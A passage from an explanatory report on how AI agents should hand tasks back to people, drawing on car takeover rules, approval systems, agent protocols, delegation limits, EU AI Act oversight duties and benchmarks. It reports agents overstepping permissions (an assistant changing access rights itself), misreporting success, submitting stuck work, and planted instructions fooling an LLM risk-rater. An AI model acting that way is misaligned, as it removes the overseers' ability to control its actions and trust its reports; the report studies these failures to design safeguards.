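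2. **Escalating warnings.** Within 4 seconds, the warning has to become stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
3. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second each second. It can't start this until at least 10 seconds after the transition demand, except after a severe failure.
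4. **Standstill.** The car stops unless the driver takes over first. It can't drive off again without the driver's input.

The driver can override the system at any time. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are paying attention, for example by checking where they are looking, before it switches the automation off. This reduces the risk that a sleepy driver will grab the wheel and end the warnings without being ready to drive.

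The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed 25.7 seconds to take over, so 10 seconds wouldn't have been enough. If the car had started braking at the normal limit from 70 mph after 10 seconds, it would have stopped about 18 seconds in, and the driver would have taken over a stationary car. That is much better than a moving car with nobody in control, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is hardly safe.

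The regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists amendments in force since 4 January 2023 that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. If a car gives 10 seconds of warning and then stops at the normal braking limit, it covers about 200 metres from 60 km/h and about 520 metres from 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect a planned event much further ahead.

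Newer UN rules deal with vehicles that do all the driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story in The Korea Herald, reports that a UN forum adopted them in June 2026 and that they don't cover assisted systems. They aren't in force yet. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

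Regulation 157 gives manufacturers a time limit in seconds to meet, while GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the new rules as relying more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without normal driver controls. Even if such a vehicle can call on remote assistance, nobody on board can take the wheel, so it needs a safe way to stop by itself. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those the forum could amend at the same meeting, so anyone designing to its timings should check the current text.

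### A procedure for agents

An office agent can use most of the sequence in Regulation 157. The main change is the order, because a car usually has to warn the driver while it is still moving, but an office agent can often stop first and then explain.

1. **Reach a safe hold.** This is a state the agent can keep without further harm while it waits for a person. The agent stops making commitments, suspends anything scheduled to happen automatically and checks that the suspension worked. Simply doing nothing isn't a safe hold if a payment will go out at 16:00.
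2. **Warn early.** If the agent can see that it may have to hand the task back, it should say so before it gets stuck. The latest sensible time for the handback is the deadline minus the time the person needs to respond, understand the situation and finish the work. As with the drivers, the company should allow for her slow responses as well as her average one.
3. **Summarise the state and the unfinished effects.** The agent lists what it has done, what is half done, what will happen without further action and what it doesn't know. It attaches the evidence, because the person can't look out of a windscreen to check.
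4. **Confirm that a named person has accepted.** A message to a shared inbox doesn't transfer a task to anyone. Pilots hand over an aircraft by saying who has the controls and having the other pilot repeat it. The agent can ask the new owner to reply with the next thing she intends to do, which tests whether she has understood more than a click would.
5. **Keep monitoring until then.** The agent maintains the hold, updates the summary if something changes and contacts the next person on the list if nobody accepts. It doesn't resume the work on its own, even if the obstacle disappears.

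After the person accepts the task, software should remove the agent's ability to act on it. Otherwise both may work on it at once, as the first officer and the autopilots did at Nagoya. If she wants the agent to continue later, she should explicitly give the task back, with an updated scope record.

None of the experiments described here tested this procedure on office agents. Asking the manager for the next action is the step with the weakest support, since a busy manager could copy the answer from the summary. But answering takes her only one sentence, and a wrong answer would be very informative.

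### Returning a half-finished order

Suppose the manager approved the contract with B on Thursday, on the condition that B cover the company's two older servers. By 12:30 on Friday, the agent has sent a purchase order, scheduled a first payment of €19,000 and created accounts for B's engineers. Then B's contract arrives, and it excludes the older servers. B's salesperson will discuss this only with an employee, by telephone.

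A request for a decision isn't enough here. The manager could reply "get them to include the servers", but the agent has no way to do it. So it suspends the payment, disables the accounts and leaves the contract unsigned. It doesn't withdraw the purchase order, because that would end B's offer, and B has confirmed in writing that the order isn't binding until both sides sign. At 12:40 it telephones the manager and sends this message:

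> **Subject: Please take over the purchase from B by 13:30**
>
> B's contract excludes our two older servers, so it doesn't meet your condition. B will discuss this only by phone with an employee, so I can't finish the purchase. I haven't signed or paid for anything. B's offer closes at 17:00 today and the paperwork takes two hours, so you would need an agreement by 15:00. I've attached the exclusion clause, the salesperson's number and a list of everything I've started. If you can take this over, please reply with what you'll do first. If I haven't heard from you by 13:30, I'll call your deputy, who can also approve this contract. If nobody takes over, the contract will stay unsigned and support will end at midnight.

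The attached list covers the unfinished effects:

| What the agent started | State at 12:40 | What remains for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order for €38,000 | B has it, but it isn't binding | Withdraw it if she decides against B |
| First payment of €19,000, due at 16:00 | Suspended; the bank confirmed this at 12:36 | Release it after signing, or cancel it |
| Accounts for B's engineers | Disabled; nobody had logged in | Enable them after signing, or delete them |
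| Contract with B | Unsigned; excludes two servers | Negotiate, accept the exclusion or refuse |
| Support from A | Ends at midnight | Tell her department if there will be a gap |

The first four rows would be easy to lose. If she refused B by phone and thought the matter was closed, the purchase order would still be in B's system, and someone might later release the payment because it looked like a routine invoice.

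If she replies "I'll call B about the servers", she has probably understood. If she replies "I'll release the payment and sign", she has missed the reason for the handback, and the agent should point this out before treating the task as hers.

Suppose B emails at 13:10, before she has replied, and agrees to cover the servers after all. The agent should send her the email and offer to take the task back, but it should not sign yet. Although the condition she set now appears to be met, she may already be on the telephone to B or may have decided to wait for A. Checking with her might delay signing by a few minutes, which matters little when the deadline is almost two hours away.

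### Where the comparison with driving fails

A car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second, so its warnings have to be short. Most office tasks can wait for hours, so the agent has time to write a proper summary and the manager has time to read it and ask questions. The driving results are therefore of almost no use for estimating how many minutes she needs, although the differences between people and the gap between accepting a task and understanding it probably apply to office work too.

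When a car hands back control, the person who should take over is already in the driver's seat and can see the road. An agent in an office may have to find someone who is both available and authorised, and that person may see only what the agent sends. Naming the new owner and attaching evidence therefore matter more in an office than in a car.

Some software tasks can't be paused safely, because stopping partway leaves a system half changed. Suppose an agent is moving 4,000 supplier records into a new payment system and stops after 2,500. Staff who look in the old system may pay an invoice that the new one has already paid, and the risk grows the longer the move is left unfinished. Here the safe hold might be to finish the move, reverse it or block all supplier payments until someone takes over.

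Which of these is possible depends on decisions made before the agent starts. Designers can divide the work into batches that each leave both systems consistent, and have the agent record which batches are complete. Some databases can also treat a group of changes as a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. Neither method can recall an email or a payment that has reached a supplier, so the agent should send those only after the changes it can reverse have succeeded.

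A few tasks have no good stopping point. For those, the company should assign someone with the access and practice to finish the work, and have them follow it from the start, because it can't rely on the agent to brief someone new halfway through.

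## Carrying requests through enterprise software

The purchasing agent sends its request about supplier B on Wednesday morning, and the manager may not answer until Friday. Before then, the agent's server may restart, B may revise its offer, or the manager may fall ill. When an answer arrives, the software has to find the paused task, confirm that the answer came from someone with authority, and check that B's offer hasn't changed since that person saw it.

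The software also has to stop the agent from going ahead on its own. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing the required request.

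This is a single anecdote, and the article doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded or how often it happened. But the proposed remedy makes sense even if such attempts are rare. The assistant gets a connection that can check permissions but not change them. A separate service makes the changes, and only after it finds an approval in the company's records. Similarly, the purchasing agent should be able to prepare B's contract, but only a separate signing service should be able to sign it. An urgent email could then cause the agent to make an unnecessary request at most.

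### From pause to resumption

A request to change a goal goes through seven steps:

1. The agent saves its state, including the scope record, B's offer and a list of everything it has started.
2. An approval system registers a pending decision, which still exists if the agent crashes.
3. The system routes the decision to someone with the authority to make it.
4. It verifies who answered.
5. It checks that the answer applies to the exact proposal that person saw.
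6. The signing service signs the contract, or the agent cancels its work on B.
7. The system records the result in a log that the agent can't edit.

The manager reads the request as ordinary prose, but software needs the main facts in separate fields. The pending decision about B could look like this:

```
request:       R-118
old_goal:      "renew the support contract with A
               for at most €40,000 by Friday"
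new_goal:      Buy B's product with a two-year commitment,
               €38,000 in total
reason:        A withdrew the product on Monday
document:      B's offer of 8 December, fingerprint 7c1e90b4
answers:       buy from B / ask A for an exception /
               let support end
expires:       Friday 11 December 2026, 15:00 CET
if_no_answer:  Sign nothing
```

The fingerprint, which engineers call a hash, is a short code that software calculates from a document. A real one is much longer than the example here. If B changes a single character of the offer, the code no longer matches. The expiry time applies to the question. An approval needs its own, which here could be 17:00 on Friday, when B's offer closes.

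### Waiting for an answer

A program that keeps running while it waits for a person can easily fail. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's guidance for companies that build agents, gives an example from AWS's own hosting service. If waiting for a reviewer blocks the program's health check, the service ends the session after 15 minutes, which may be too soon for a manager to respond.

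A durable workflow avoids this by saving its state and stopping the program until someone answers. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the software-hosting company Cloudflare, describes a function that can pause a task for months or longer without keeping an agent running.

Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates after 24 hours and gives up after 7 days. A request sent at 9:30 on Wednesday would trigger a reminder at 13:30 and reach the manager's boss at 9:30 on Thursday, which seems reasonable. But the request would stay open until the following Wednesday, almost five days after B's offer had closed. Timers for a change of goal should count back from the deadline, not forward from the request.

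If nobody answers, AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the operation. For the purchasing agent, blocking leaves B's contract unsigned, as stated in the request. Blocking is a worse default when a task is half finished, and the system should instead use whatever safe hold its designers prepared.

The software also needs a rule for late answers. If the manager approves B at 18:00 on Friday, the system should tell her that the offer has closed. If it silently discarded her answer, she would believe she had bought support.

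### Finding someone with authority

AWS suggests sorting operations into tiers by risk. An agent can read information without approval, and one reviewer approves low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Fixed rules should assign the tier. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model given the same untrusted material as the agent, because instructions planted in that material could cause it to rate the operation as low-risk.

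These tiers depend mostly on the type of operation, so a failed comparison with the scope record should still go to a person, even if the agent's next step is in the lowest tier. A company may also want to relax the tier for outside messages, since a purchasing agent that needs approval for every email to a supplier won't save much time.

For routine cases, AWS allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it go ahead. It advises companies to make each approval revocable and limit it to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. "Substitute toner from our usual suppliers, up to €50 an order" would be a suitable standing approval, but "Substitute products" would be too broad because it would let the agent sign with B.

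The system then has to find the right person. Liang and colleagues propose a directory for their A2H protocol in which each person has a "Human Card" listing their role, skills, contact details and availability. An agent can search for an available person with a tag such as "deployment_approval". This is a sensible way to find an expert, but a tag is too crude to establish authority over a contract. The directory would also need to record how much each person may spend and for how long they may commit the company. Those limits should come from company policy, not from people's descriptions of themselves.

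Sometimes no single person has all the authority required. Suppose the manager may spend €40,000, but only the finance director may approve a commitment of more than one year. The system should create one pending decision with two required approvals, both tied to the same offer. Either person can stop the purchase by refusing.

If the agent asked the manager and the finance director separately, it could combine approvals of different contracts. For example, the manager might approve B's offer at 10:00 on Thursday, and the finance director might agree at 14:00 on condition that B removes an automatic renewal and raises the price by €1,000. The manager hasn't approved those terms, so she needs to see the revised contract, even though its price of €39,000 is still within her limit.

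### Tying the answer to the proposal

The system needs proof that a person gave an answer before acting on it. As Biometric Update points out, a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. An ordinary sign-in may be enough for routine requests, but riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check on the approver's phone. Developers who copy Cloudflare's sample code should change how it identifies the approver. Its function for approving expenses accepts the approver's name from whoever calls it, but a real system should take the name from the approver's sign-in.

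The next task is to limit what the answer authorises. In the article's design, an employee asks the assistant for permission to view a dashboard. When she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The request system accepts a matching submission once. If the connection fails and the assistant resubmits the request, it gets the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard requires a new confirmation.

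B's contract is harder because the final document may not exist when the manager decides. On Thursday she approves B's offer, on condition that B covers the company's two older servers, and the contract arrives on Friday. Its fingerprint will differ from the offer's even if nothing important has changed. So on Thursday the system should store the terms she approved as separate fields: the supplier, the price, the length of the commitment, the cost of leaving early and the two servers. On Friday the signing service should compare the contract with those fields, and refuse to sign if a term differs or the contract adds an obligation. A program may miss new obligations in a long contract, so someone may have to read it. Once that check is complete, the fingerprint of the final contract ensures that nobody replaces the document before signature.

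Facts can also change after approval without affecting the contract. In the dashboard example, the service that grants access first checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If she has since moved to another account, the process pauses for review. For the purchase from B, the signing service should confirm that the approval hasn't expired, that the manager hasn't withdrawn it and that she still has authority over the budget.

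Suppose A writes on Thursday afternoon that it will support existing customers for another year after all. B's contract still matches the approval, and the manager still has authority. But she approved B because A had withdrawn, and that reason no longer holds. Comparing the contract with the approval won't reveal this, so the agent has to check the news against the "reason" field, suspend the signature and tell her. If she still prefers B, she can confirm with one click.

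After signing, the agent should check the result before reporting it. An approved request can still be blocked. For example, an employee may have permission to view a dashboard but no licence for the software. The purchasing agent shouldn't report that support is in place until B has returned a countersigned contract.

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The log should also contain the proposal exactly as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise an auditor could tell that the manager approved at 10:04 on Thursday, but not whether the message mentioned the two-year commitment. Refused attempts should be logged too, because the company would want to know if the agent tried to sign before anyone approved, even though the signing service stopped it.

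### What current protocols can express

Agents built by different companies need common message formats to carry such requests. Three protocols cover parts of the process, but none has a standard field for the old goal and the new one.

| | Missing input | Approval of one action | Change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol, elicitation | Yes | Yes, if the tool asks before acting | Only as text that the protocol doesn't interpret |
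| Agent2Agent, task states | Yes | Yes, but each implementer decides what the approval covers | Only as text or through a custom extension |
| Agent Payments Protocol, mandates | No | Yes, for one exact purchase | Partly: a new mandate can set new limits, but doesn't say what they replace |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specifies how a tool's server can ask the user a question during a call, either through a form or by sending the user to a web page. The user can accept, decline or cancel. Closing the window, for example, counts as cancelling, so the software can distinguish a refusal from a missing answer and ask again later.

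Forms are deliberately limited to text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and lists of choices, with no nested structures. A form can still offer the manager the three answers about B, with the old and new goals in the accompanying message. The protocol also lets the server set a default answer, and recommends that applications fill it in beforehand. For a change of goal, the server should omit the default so that the manager has to choose.

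A bigger limitation is that only the server can ask the question, and only while it is handling a call. If the agent tries to create a purchase order for B, the purchasing system can ask the manager to confirm the new supplier. But when the agent reads A's email on Monday, it isn't making a call that could prompt such a question. A company can get around this by giving the agent a tool solely for requesting a change of goal. Another protocol, Agent Client Protocol, lets agents ask users structured questions directly, as its *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced in July, but it mainly connects coding agents to editing software.

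Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how MCP resumes a call after the user answers the server's questions. The server ends the original call by returning a list of questions and a block of saved state. The application collects the answers and repeats the call with the answers and saved state attached, so the server doesn't need to remember anything in between. The server should put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request into the saved state, protect them against tampering, and reject a repeated call that doesn't match.

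This comes close to tying an answer to an exact proposal, but it has two gaps. An application could repeat the call twice with the same approval, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record. Also, a short expiry time only suits questions answered within minutes, the typical wait Cloudflare gives for MCP elicitation. In the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a product head at the database company Supabase says its tools will use the new method to confirm a project's cost or a query that would delete data. In both cases, someone already at the keyboard approves a single action.

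For a decision that takes days, the server can use the web-page option to send the manager to the company's approval system, where she signs in. This keeps her answer away from the agent. "Accept" then means only that she agreed to open the page. She hasn't approved B until she does so in the approval system.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the protocol's "input required" state as an interruption in which the agent needs more input from the user to proceed. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added an "authorisation required" state for steps that exceed the agent's authority. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, explains that the protocol does not define the scope, duration or revocation of an approval given in this state. An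 agent is not allowed to assume that the approval covers even later messages about the same task.

A2A also has no field for a task's goal. A task has an ID, a status and a history, but the receiving agent works out what to do from the text of the messages. So software can't compare the old goal with the new one unless the company adds fields for them through an extension, where the fields in the sample message above would fit. AGNTCY suggests a similar extension in which the calling agent names the operation it wants. It warns that this declaration must only narrow the agent's permissions, because an agent could otherwise grant itself authority by claiming it.

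The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording a goal. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has separate mandates for the order and the payment. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase and contains the fingerprint of the seller's signed order. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent can complete a purchase while the user is away. The user approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, not a language model.

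If the manager's original open mandate had named A as the only supplier, B would have to check the order against that limit and reject it. If the mandate had only capped the price at €40,000, B's offer would pass. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, such as a maximum commitment, as long as they specify exactly how software should check them. The company's own signing service should also check the order against the limits, because B wants the sale.

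To switch to B, the manager would sign a new mandate. It could describe the new purchase precisely, but it would not show that the purchase replaces the renewal with A, or why. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs can require the user to come back and confirm. This helps catch misunderstood orders, but only if the seller notices the problem, and B has no way of knowing that the manager asked for a renewal with A.

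### Authority in chains of agents

Suppose the purchasing agent delegates the paperwork to a contract agent and tells it to sign with B, which the manager never approved. Even if the purchasing agent passes on the scope record, the contract agent could ignore or misread it. The system that grants permission to sign should therefore determine the contract agent's authority itself.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a simple rule for this. An agent can do only what every party in the chain above it is allowed to do and what it is allowed to do itself. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the sets of actions permitted to the manager, the purchasing agent and the contract agent, the contract agent's authority is

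C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃,

which contains only the actions found in all three sets. Permissions that have expired don't count.

| | Suppliers | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any | €40,000 |
| Purchasing agent, for this task | A only | €40,000 |
| Contract agent | Any | €100,000 |
| What the contract agent may sign | A only | €40,000 |

The contract agent can't sign with B, however the purchasing agent words the instruction. Tallam notes that existing permission systems usually check only one party in the chain, often the most recent caller. Such a system would allow the contract because the request comes from an agent with a €100,000 limit. Under the rule, the manager's approval has to add B to the purchasing agent's permissions for this task. She can't give either agent more authority than she has, so if she isn't allowed to commit the company for two years, her approval won't be enough.

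A request for approval has to travel back up the chain of agents to a person. In A2A, when the contract agent stops because it needs authorisation, the purchasing agent can put its own task into the same state, and each agent further up can do the same until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY argues that this person needs to see both the objective they delegated and the specific action proposed by an agent several steps away. This seems right, and showing the old and new goals allows the same comparison. But only the action, its target and the task number are precise enough for software to enforce afterwards.

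Each agent that passes the request up could also reword it. "Sign a two-year contract with B" might reach the manager as "complete the support renewal". The approval system should show her the original request and the relevant clause of the contract, both taken directly from the pending decision.

The chain doesn't help if the contract agent changes the goal without asking. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The purchasing agent sees the contract agent's task number and status, but not its plan. If the contract agent starts negotiating with the wrong supplier, its status still appears as "working". The company therefore needs to compare the contract agent's actions with the scope record at a point where it can see them, and compare the finished contract with the record when it comes back.

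Some of the parts needed to track authority already exist. Biometric Update mentions two extensions of OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software access to accounts. One lets an agent act on a user's behalf and records both identities. The other lets a request name a single action on a single resource. AP2 doesn't yet cover how one shopping agent transfers a mandate to another. AGNTCY has outlined an approval that would combine the agents' identities, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time, but its service doesn't issue such approvals yet.

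### Two research proposals

Liang and colleagues' A2H and Tallam's architecture both include a message for bringing in a person. When an A2H agent needs help, it creates an "intent packet" with the reason for the request, the context and the input it needs. Software turns this into an email or a chat message with buttons, then converts the reply into a record containing the request's number, the person's identity, the decision and any comments.

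The packet can describe a change of goal, but the format doesn't require the agent to state the old goal. An agent that misunderstands its task could fill in every field and still ask the manager to choose between two of B's contracts. The reply refers to the request by number but contains no fingerprint of what the person saw, so the approval system would have to add one.

Tallam's Escalate primitive starts from the agent's saved state. A policy engine suspends the agent, registers a pending approval and sends the context to a higher authority. The approver can say yes or no, narrow the agent's permissions or modify its plan, so the finance director could answer "yes, but for one year only" and the engine would enforce that limit. But the higher authority may be another agent, so a company that wants a person to decide has to say so in its policy.

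Escalate has an important advantage when a goal needs to change, because its engine can check an agent's plan before the agent takes any of the steps. It could stop the purchasing agent on Monday, when the agent first plans to buy from B, while A2H's triggers might not apply until the agent is about to sign. Tallam acknowledges that many current agents don't expose their plans in a form that an engine can check, so this advantage may be hard to obtain.

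Neither proposal has been tested much. Liang and colleagues tried A2H in one simulated case, the repair of a shop's checkout service, and compared it with an ordinary chat-based agent only qualitatively. Tallam built and tested the core of the policy engine. In every trial, the engine correctly limited delegated authority and kept records complete enough to reconstruct what had happened. Each decision took less than 10 microseconds. These results are good evidence that the rule for chains of agents is practical to compute. They provide little evidence about Escalate as a way of consulting people, because the delay that matters there is the manager's half hour. Tallam leaves a test of the full system with working agents to future research.

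A company could reasonably use A2H's approach to reach people and Tallam's to decide what their answers permit, but it would have to run its own tests of the combination.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system in a safe state. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

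The article doesn't require a person to approve every action and doesn't specify message fields or time limits. A request that hides the two-year commitment would be hard to reconcile with its aims, even if the manager clicked "Approve". The purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because buying software support isn't among the uses the Act lists. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk.

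These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as machinery and medical devices.

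## Testing the channel and staffing it

An approval system's log contains every request agents sent and every answer people gave, but not the requests agents should have sent. If supplier A withdraws its product and the purchasing agent never mentions it, the log looks the same as if A had withdrawn nothing. To find such failures, a company has to deliberately create situations in which the goal needs to change and check whether the agent raises them.

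### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Changes never raised | Real changes of goal that agents didn't report, divided by all real changes |
| Needless requests | Requests that needed no decision from a person, divided by all requests |
| Unwanted changes approved | Unwanted changes that supervisors approved, divided by all unwanted changes that reached them |
| Time to an answer | Time from the request to a valid answer, for the slowest requests as well as the typical one |
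| Work correctly resumed | Answers that the agent then carried out exactly, divided by all answers |

A company has to look at the first two measures together, because an agent can avoid missing any change by asking about everything, or avoid needless requests by never asking. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) treats the rate at which agents decline to act as a warning sign, since a high rate may point to missing tools or unclear policies.

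When the company measures the average time to an answer, it should count unanswered requests as still open. Otherwise the average improves whenever a difficult request expires. The company should also record how long the agent took to ask after the change occurred, because a manager who answers in ten minutes can't make up for a two-day delay in asking.

An agent also has to resume correctly after a refusal. If the manager decides to let support end but the agent leaves its purchase order open at supplier B, the agent hasn't carried out her decision.

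### Planting changes

A planted change is an event that testers insert into a realistic task after deciding what the agent should do about it. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) has a test format that a company could copy. Each test case lists the starting information, an event that changes the situation, the allowed actions, which of them are acceptable and why. The agent must choose exactly one of four actions: answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. Testers can then check whether its choice is on the list of acceptable actions, without judging how sensible its explanation sounds.

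For the purchasing agent, the cases might look like this:

| Planted event | Right response |
|---|---|
| A withdraws the product | Ask the manager, and sign nothing |
| A colleague has already renewed the contract | Tell the manager and stop |
| The finance department freezes new spending | Ask the manager which instruction to follow |
| A's ordering page breaks, but A accepts orders by email | Order by email |
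| A raises its price from €36,000 to €39,000 | Renew, since the price is within the limit |

The broken page and the price rise are controls, which look like trouble but don't require changing the goal. Without them, an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score. Some benchmarks for coding agents also include controls. *CONTRA* (2026) tests agents on 419 programming tasks with something missing and 80 complete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers the agent's score.

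Testers should run the cases on a copy of the company's systems and judge the result by what changed there, not by the agent's own report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defends this principle. In the *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests, agents with an unreachable goal sometimes invented buttons that didn't exist, filled in the wrong fields or reported success too early, although they could have reported the problem.

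Reviewers need to be tested with planted cases too. In its study of permission prompts, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. A company could add a request with a hidden flaw to the manager's queue, make sure her approval has no effect, and tell her about it right afterwards.

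The company would need more than 20 planted flaws to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If she spots 14 of 20, her measured rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The company should spread the tests over busy and quiet days, since reviewers get worse as they receive more prompts.

### What benchmarks show about asking

Researchers have published several tests of whether agents ask when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding. It has 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one query is for "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact only if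 asked about a planted gap.

The table gives the results as database queries / coding. A model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% |
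| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% |

An agent that resolves three gaps out of four still fails, so the share of gaps that the models asked about is more informative than the pass rate. That share is low, especially for coding. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A company would want to know which problem its agent has, because a prompt to report doubts could help an agent that notices gaps but probably not one that misses them.

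Trinh and colleagues combine the two question measures into a single score, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either measure is low. An agent that covers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. The combined score stops agents from gaming the test, but a company should keep the measures separate, since missing a two-year commitment does far more harm than asking a needless question.

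The benchmark also shows that testers should introduce changes partway through the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database task when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Most of the gaps became visible only once it had started. Training also helped a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, which asked better questions and passed more tasks after being rewarded for relevant questions and penalised for irrelevant ones. Training on database queries helped with coding too.

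Another benchmark is closer to A's withdrawal because its goals are impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing the tools that every successful run of a task had used. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. These rates are high for models that had been told to check. A purchasing agent gets no such instruction, and A withdraws only after the agent has started.

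In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 69 software-operations tasks to produce 2,208 prompts. Some prompts named the exact object to change, and others used a phrase like "the old one". Five combinations of model and coding product asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs and completed the task safely in 15.5% to 36.8%. The success rates are low partly because a run that stopped with a sensible question didn't count as a success.

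The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. This is a problem for any company that relies on an agent to be more careful when a mistake would do more damage.

How often the model asked also depended on the product. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. If so, a dedicated tool for requesting a change of goal, which MCP makes necessary anyway, might also get the purchasing agent to ask more often.

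*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents received a missing piece of information at a fixed point in each task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the information and 80% of the time when they had it from the start. Success was 78% when the information came after 10% of the work and 50% when it came after 30%. After 70%, it no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed valuable until about halfway. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but it makes sense that agents need information about the goal earlier, because everything they do depends on it.

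When the models could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is too late for most questions about the goal.

**When the user doesn't know either.** All these tests assume that someone knows the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know it. In their running example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments, unaware that the payments that timed out have usually gone through. The request logs contain evidence of this, but an agent that follows the instruction charges customers twice. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the user's partial instruction than with full requirements.

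The agent wouldn't need to ask "Should I avoid charging twice?" here, but telling the manager "Your logs show that these customers have already paid" would be very useful. Company tests should therefore include a few facts that the manager doesn't know and the agent can find, such as a clause in which B excludes older servers. The agent passes if it tells her the fact before she approves.

The test designs are more useful to a company than the rates, because most of these models have newer successors and coding tasks have clearer right answers than office work.

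### Why most requests may be false alarms

Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps, but in ordinary work most actions have nothing to do with a change of goal. This difference affects how many of an agent's requests are real.

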